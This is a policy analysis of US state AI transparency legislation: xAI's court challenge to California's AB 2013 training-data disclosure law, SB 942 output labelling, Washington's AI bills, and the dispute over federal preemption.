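xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court on December 29, 2025. It argued that AB 2013 compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, takes its property by destroying the value of its trade secrets, and is too vague for a company to know what it must publish. The company then asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. In the motion it said the law "hands competitors a roadmap", as quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

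On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal ruled that xAI had not shown it was likely to win its case, one of the requirements for a preliminary injunction.

The property claim failed for lack of detail. Courts in the region require a company to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in its field, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that xAI had not done so. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but faulted xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI may be able to supply the missing detail, since courts can seal confidential evidence.

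The speech claim depended on which test applied. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Laws rarely survive this test. Commercial speech has less protection. Under the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, a law must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The *Zauderer* test is even easier for the state to meet. It lets the state require disclosure of purely factual, uncontroversial information about a product unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

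Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between companies' models. xAI had argued that California was really trying to influence its models' views, and quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". The judge traced the phrase to the California Labor Federation's arguments for the bill and found nothing like it in the bill's text. He wrote that a customer might well want to know whether a model had learned from certain medical data, and that this interest was not political. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) includes long extracts from the ruling.

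He applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. In his view, it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information.

On vagueness, Bernal found that the list of topics gave "high-level summary" enough meaning, even though the list is not exhaustive. xAI said it did not know what "dataset" meant, but it had used the word without difficulty throughout its complaint. The judge left two real uncertainties for later. The law refers in some places to data used in "training" and in others to data used in "development", and it is unclear whether it requires disclosures about models that a company licenses from others. xAI had not shown that it licensed any.

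None of this settles whether AB 2013 is constitutional. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the court held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would win its free-speech claim, and said evidence might yet show that high-level summaries are of limited use for important consumer decisions. The study by Shen and colleagues and OpenAI's summary could both help xAI make that case. California has to argue that the law requires enough detail to serve the public without exposing trade secrets.

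xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" in a brief quoted by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. That court had already sided with another Musk company in 2024, when X Corp. challenged a California law that made social media platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Those reports required companies to take positions on contested subjects. A list of data sources is much closer to ordinary product information, which makes AB 2013 easier to defend.

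The Coalition joined a friend-of-the-court brief that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed in support of California on July 22 with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The nonprofit's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) urges the court to use the more lenient *Zauderer* test. It relies heavily on a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about reports that drug companies must file, which treated compelled disclosures as commercial speech even though they did not propose a sale. The Knight First Amendment Institute filed its own brief the same day. According to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that brief also supports a relaxed standard and argues that people need this information as citizens as well as consumers.

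The Coalition's legal argument for AB 2013 is stronger than its case for the law's benefits. The joint brief describes parents who care whether their children's chatbots were trained on datasets known to contain child sexual abuse material, and artists who care whether developers paid for their work. Neither group can find this out from OpenAI's summary. Even if a court upheld AB 2013, they might still not find out unless California also insisted on more detail.

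When the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. The disclosure requirement remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused the case in the lower court until the appeal is over.

If California wins, the case would go back for the evidence that Bernal found missing. If xAI wins, it could get temporary relief without the law being struck down, because it has challenged AB 2013 only as it applies to itself. The court's reasoning could matter more than the result. In *xAI v. Bonta*, Simpson warns that the case could set a precedent that weakens or invalidates transparency laws across the country.

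### SB 942 and the labelling of AI output

When the Coalition announced that AB 2013 had been signed, it named SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, as another of its top priorities that year. Newsom had signed SB 942 earlier the same month. The law covers the output of AI models and applies only to providers whose generative systems have more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.1*.

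Such a provider must offer a free tool for checking whether its system made or altered an image, video or audio recording. It must also let users add a visible label to what they make, and must embed a hidden label that identifies the provider, the system and version, and the time of creation. The hidden label is a form of provenance data, which is information attached to a file that records where the file came from. The labelling duties do not cover text, so they would not help a teacher who suspects that AI wrote a student's essay.

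SB 942 was due to take effect on the same day as AB 2013. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the date to August 2, 2026, and added duties that take effect later for large online platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices.

Unlike AB 2013, SB 942 has its own penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Compliance is also much easier to check, because anyone can generate an image and look for the label.

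## Washington, other states and the dispute over federal preemption

Less than four months after California adopted AB 2013, Jaisimha was urging legislators in his home state to pass the same requirements. Representative Clyde Shavers, a Democrat and a member of Washington's AI Task Force, had introduced two bills modeled on California's laws. HB 1168 would have required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It failed in 2025, and its successor, HB 2503, failed in 2026. HB 1170, which dealt with labelling AI output, became law in 2026 in a much weaker form.

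### Jaisimha's testimony in Washington

Jaisimha testified for both bills before the House technology committee on January 17, 2025. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Two AI transparency bills get first hearing in Washington legislature* (2025), he said that California had "heavily debated, negotiated, and passed" the requirements in HB 1168, and that companies worldwide were preparing to follow them. A company already writing a summary for California would have little extra work for Washington. He also said the bill would give Washington residents the same protections as Californians.

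The point about cost is sound, but it weakens the point about protection. Developers post their AB 2013 summaries on public websites, where people in Seattle can read them as easily as people in San Francisco. HB 1168 would mainly have given Washington its own power to enforce the rules, including a penalty of $5,000 a day, which AB 2013 lacks.

Jaisimha also argued that developers already had the information. "When people scrape, they have to keep track of what they scraped," he said in Richmond's article *AI bills aim at transparency, protection of intellectual property*.

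He pointed to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body whose leading members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and said it had already agreed on standards that complied with HB 1170. These standards attach provenance data to a file as a cryptographically signed record, so software can detect tampering.

Companies can use the standard to label their output, but the labels may not last. A screenshot of an image, for example, does not include the attached record. Ryan Harkins of Microsoft told the AI Task Force in July 2025 that such disclosures could be fairly easy to remove, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Washington State AI Task Force works on getting transparency and disclosure right* (2025). He suggested requiring labels that were difficult to remove or that companies could recover.

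### The case against HB 1168

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1168* (2025) lists opposition from the Association of Washington Business, the Washington Technology Industry Association, TechNet and the Washington Retail Association. Opponents did not want private individuals to be able to sue under the bill. They also said the legislature should wait for the AI Task Force's recommendations, and that the task force and others had not had enough time to study the draft. They argued that Washington's legislature, unlike California's full-time one, could not keep correcting its law throughout the year.

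Representative Stephanie Barnard, a Republican, wanted to use California as a test. Richmond quoted her as saying, "Let's wait a little while and see how this pans out." The committee's chair, Cindy Ryu, replied that waiting for Congress or the task force was not viable.

Barnard's argument had some merit, since the first California summaries were too vague to be much use and Washington could have learned from them. The task force objection no longer held after December 2025, when the Washington State AI Task Force's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Interim Report* (2025) recommended training-data disclosure.

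TechNet also said the bill could force companies to reveal trade secrets, and Joshua Penner, a Republican member, proposed adding protections for them. The committee rejected the proposal after Shelley Kloba, a Democrat, called it a "loophole" that would let companies hide whatever they considered secret. GeekWire quoted one lawyer who was concerned about the lack of a trade-secret exemption and another, Ian Crosby, who thought the bills did too little to help copyright owners find out whether developers had used their work.

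Chamber of Progress, an industry group that had opposed California's AB 2013, sent the only witness who testified as neutral on HB 1168. According to the notes of that testimony, the witness used the Coalition's comparison with a food label but also asked for changes to discourage spurious lawsuits.

On January 28 the committee approved the bill 8–5, with several concessions. Companies that used another developer's AI through a software connection, without substantially modifying it, would not count as developers. The attorney general would have to give developers 45 days to fix any violation that could be fixed. The committee also removed from the summary the period in which a developer collected its data and whether the data included copyrighted material. This removal made the bill much less useful to authors and artists, whom Shavers had hoped to help.

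### Lobbying or the budget?

HB 1168 then went to the House Appropriations Committee, because enforcing it would cost money. Jaisimha testified for it there on February 25. The committee had until February 28 to act and did not vote on the bill.

The Transparency Coalition's *Tech lobby and a tight budget end bid for Washington State AI* (2025) blames the bill's failure more on lobbying than on the budget. It says that Microsoft and Amazon worked against the bill alongside national lobbyists, and that "a few key Democrats" on the committee, whom it does not name, would not support it.

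The attorney general's office estimated that enforcement would cost $1.6 million in 2025–2027, $1 million in 2027–2029 and $500,000 in 2029–2031. Washington faced a shortfall of $10 billion to $15 billion, and legislators were reluctant to create any new program. Still, $1.6 million was about 0.002% of a two-year budget of roughly $70 billion.

HB 1170's history helps separate the two explanations. After leaving the technology committee in January 2025, the bill went to the Rules Committee instead of Appropriations, and it also failed that year. In 2026 Appropriations approved HB 1170 by 18–9, but HB 2503 stalled there. Both bills would have given the attorney general a new law to enforce. The budget probably made HB 1168 easy to drop, but a bill with enough political support could overcome that obstacle. This fits the Coalition's account better than a purely financial explanation, although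 it doesn't show that lobbyists changed anyone's vote.

### One law and another failure in 2026

Jaisimha testified for HB 1170 again on January 14, 2026. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026) records a wider range of objections this time. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, testified against the bill, and opponents said it went beyond what the law allows for commercial speech. They also argued that there was no reliable way to make permanent watermarks (signals hidden in an image or recording), so the bill would give people a false sense of security, and pointed out that California was already reconsidering the law Washington was copying.

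The House passed the bill 56–37. The Senate then removed most of the provisions that resembled SB 942, including the free detection tool and the option of a visible label. Large providers now have to include provenance data in the images, video and audio their systems create or materially alter, but only as far as is "commercially and technically reasonable". They do not have to reveal trade secrets about how their systems work.

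These changes won over many opponents. The Senate passed the bill 46–3, and the retailers' association moved from opposed to neutral, according to Washington Retail's *AI bills signed into law as Olympia’s focus on artificial intelligence grows* (2026). The House accepted the Senate's version 55–38. Governor Bob Ferguson had asked for the law, according to Nickelsburg's *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* (2026), and he signed it on March 24. It takes effect on February 1, 2027.

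Providers must attach information that lets people assess whether AI made something, but Washington no longer requires them to supply a tool for reading that information, so residents will probably have to rely on the tools that California requires.

Shavers had meanwhile replaced HB 1168 with HB 2503. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2503* (2026) restored the question about copyright and added a clause protecting developers' trade secrets, which the committee had refused to do a year earlier. Developers could give the size of their datasets in general ranges, a requirement that OpenAI's "trillions of tokens" might well have satisfied.

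Enforcement became stricter, however, because a violation would have counted as an unfair practice under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which lets both private individuals and the attorney general sue. Jon Pincus, who writes a privacy newsletter, urged legislators to keep this provision, partly because the attorney general's office was short of money. The main example in Pincus's testimony, *HB 2503 (AI Training data)*, was the abuse images found in LAION-5B, since nobody has a complete list of the models trained on that dataset.

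The technology committee approved HB 2503 on January 28, 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 2503* (2026), the bill's last recorded action was its referral to Appropriations two days later.

### Training-data bills elsewhere

In February 2025 the Transparency Coalition was closely following two other training-data bills, including AB 412, California's bill for copyright owners. Jaisimha welcomed AB 412 and said the Coalition would press its author to add a way for people to request deletion. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* still listed the bill as active in spring 2026.

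The other bill, Virginia's HB 2250, concerned consumers' right to opt out of having their data used for training. Legislators sent it to a technology committee for study. An opt-out would have been weaker than the opt-in rule Jaisimha wants, but unlike AB 2013, it would have limited what developers could do with people's data.

New York has come closest to following California. Its training-data transparency bill passed the Assembly in June 2025 and the Senate on June 4, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *A 6578* (2025). MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reports that the bill would require more detail than California's AB 2013 about datasets, copyrighted material and personal information. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to decide whether to sign it.

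Hochul's recent record gives supporters some reason to worry. On November 20 she vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI providers warn users that answers might be inaccurate, even though it had passed almost unanimously. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she thought it might violate free-speech protections because it also covered artistic content that nobody expects to be factual. That objection applies less to a web page where a company describes its datasets. But trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the warnings on constitutional grounds, and xAI is already challenging AB 2013 on free-speech grounds.

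### The turn to chatbots and children

By early 2025 the Coalition was also backing four Nebraska bills to protect children online, only one of which dealt with AI-generated material. A year later it had a bigger success with Washington's HB 2225, which regulates companion chatbots, those that can act like a friend or partner. Pincus writes in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* that Jaisimha testified in support of the bill. At a hearing on the Senate version, SB 5984, he said there was some confusion over its definitions, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony*.

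Ferguson signed HB 2225 on the same day as HB 1170. From January 1, 2027, a companion chatbot must tell users that it is not human at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, or every hour if the user is a minor. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Chatbots may not have sexually explicit conversations with minors or use manipulative techniques on them, such as making a child feel guilty for leaving. Pincus wanted the ban on manipulation to cover adults too, but the final law applies it only to minors.

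HB 2225 lets private individuals sue, which business groups strongly opposed. The Washington Liability Reform Coalition asked Ferguson to veto part of the bill, arguing that private lawsuits would create uncertainty for companies trying to comply, according to Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026). He signed it unchanged, so a provision for private lawsuits can't by itself explain why HB 2503 failed. HB 2225 also had the governor's support from the start and testimony from parents about harm to children, while few people can point to a comparable injury from an undisclosed dataset.

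The chatbot law also moves away from Jaisimha's original focus on training data, since it regulates how a product behaves.

Training data remains a priority for the Coalition but seems less central than before. In July 2025 the group said HB 1168 and HB 1170 were high on its priority list. In March 2026 KIRO 7's *Washington governor signs two AI safety bills into law* listed HB 1170 and HB 2225 as the Coalition's high-priority measures. That report covered only bills that had passed, so it doesn't show that the Coalition had lost interest in HB 2503. The group also joined the brief defending AB 2013 that July, but its recent legislative victories have been on labelling and child safety.

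### The fight over preemption

Federal preemption could undo much of this work. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws into a budget bill, and President Trump backed the ban. In an unsigned statement on June 26, the Transparency Coalition (2025) warned of "catastrophic consequences for consumer safety and security" and called states "the laboratories of democracy". On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

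In its statement, the Coalition accepted that federal rules would preempt state law once Congress passed them, but objected to Congress blocking state laws without passing any. Its examples of good state laws concerned deepfakes, elections, fraud, and performers' voices and likenesses. None required developers to disclose training data, perhaps because the Coalition wanted to persuade Republicans and chose laws that were popular in their states.

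On December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directed the Justice Department to challenge conflicting state laws, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). A president can't override state law by executive order, so the policy depends on courts and Congress.

The order directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI rules but not child-safety laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. Training-data laws are therefore much more vulnerable to federal challenge than laws protecting children from chatbots. This gives the Coalition a practical reason to focus on child safety, although it began that work before the order.

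Congress has since considered narrower forms of preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override certain state laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models". That probably includes AB 2013, since choosing training data is part of developing a model. The draft would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, but authors and parents would not learn from those disclosures what data a model was trained on.

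In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also override state AI laws. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Eleveld had predicted that state laws would push Congress to act, and they may have, but both drafts would take some power from the states.

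The main argument for preemption is that companies can't follow many different sets of rules. Aodhan Downey of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, called it "just an impossible place to be" when complying with one state's law means breaking another's. *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (Sanford, 2026) also quotes the Washington Technology Industry Association, which called HB 1170 "unworkable" and said its definitions conflicted with other states' laws.

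State legislators told Sanford that the lack of federal action made their own work more urgent. Senator Lisa Wellman, who spent decades in the technology industry and sponsored the Senate's chatbot bill, said AI products could do "real, incredible damage".

### Would matching state laws solve the problem?

Jaisimha proposes that states address complaints about conflicting rules by adopting the same ones. Shavers also presented his bills as consistent with California's. Even so, the training-data bills became less similar over time.

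| | AB 2013 in California | HB 1168 after committee changes | HB 2503 as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics in the summary | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Whether data include copyrighted material | Yes | No | Yes |
| Period of data collection | Yes | No | No |
| Naming sources | Sources or owners | Sources or owners | Sources |
| Protection for trade secrets | No exemption in the law itself | None | Yes |
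| Enforcement | No penalty of its own | Attorney general, $5,000 a day | Attorney general and private lawsuits |

Despite these differences, a developer could have complied with every state's law by publishing a single page that answered all the questions. Many chatbot rules are also compatible. California requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to AI, and Washington will require it every hour, so hourly reminders satisfy both. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) still summarizes enough differences for clients that working through them costs money, especially for a small company. The strictest state also ends up setting the standard for everyone. If Hochul signs New York's bill, developers may have to write much fuller summaries than California's law has produced so far.

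Industry groups are partly responsible for the patchwork. According to the Transparency Coalition, Shavers changed HB 1168 to make it more acceptable to local technology lobbyists. Business groups also helped to narrow HB 1170, making it less like SB 942. Some of the requested changes were sensible, since an exact copy of AB 2013 would have repeated any flaws in it. Harkins, the Microsoft executive, suggested that AB 2013 might contain a "structural error" because it requires information about the data used to train AI systems, such as ChatGPT, when developers train the models underneath them.

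Copying also weakens the Coalition's argument that states are laboratories, because fifty identical laws would test only one approach. Matching laws are also open to the same legal challenges. Washington and California are both in the Ninth Circuit, so a ruling against California's AB 2013 on free-speech grounds would also threaten a Washington copy. That ruling would not be binding in New York, which is in a different circuit.
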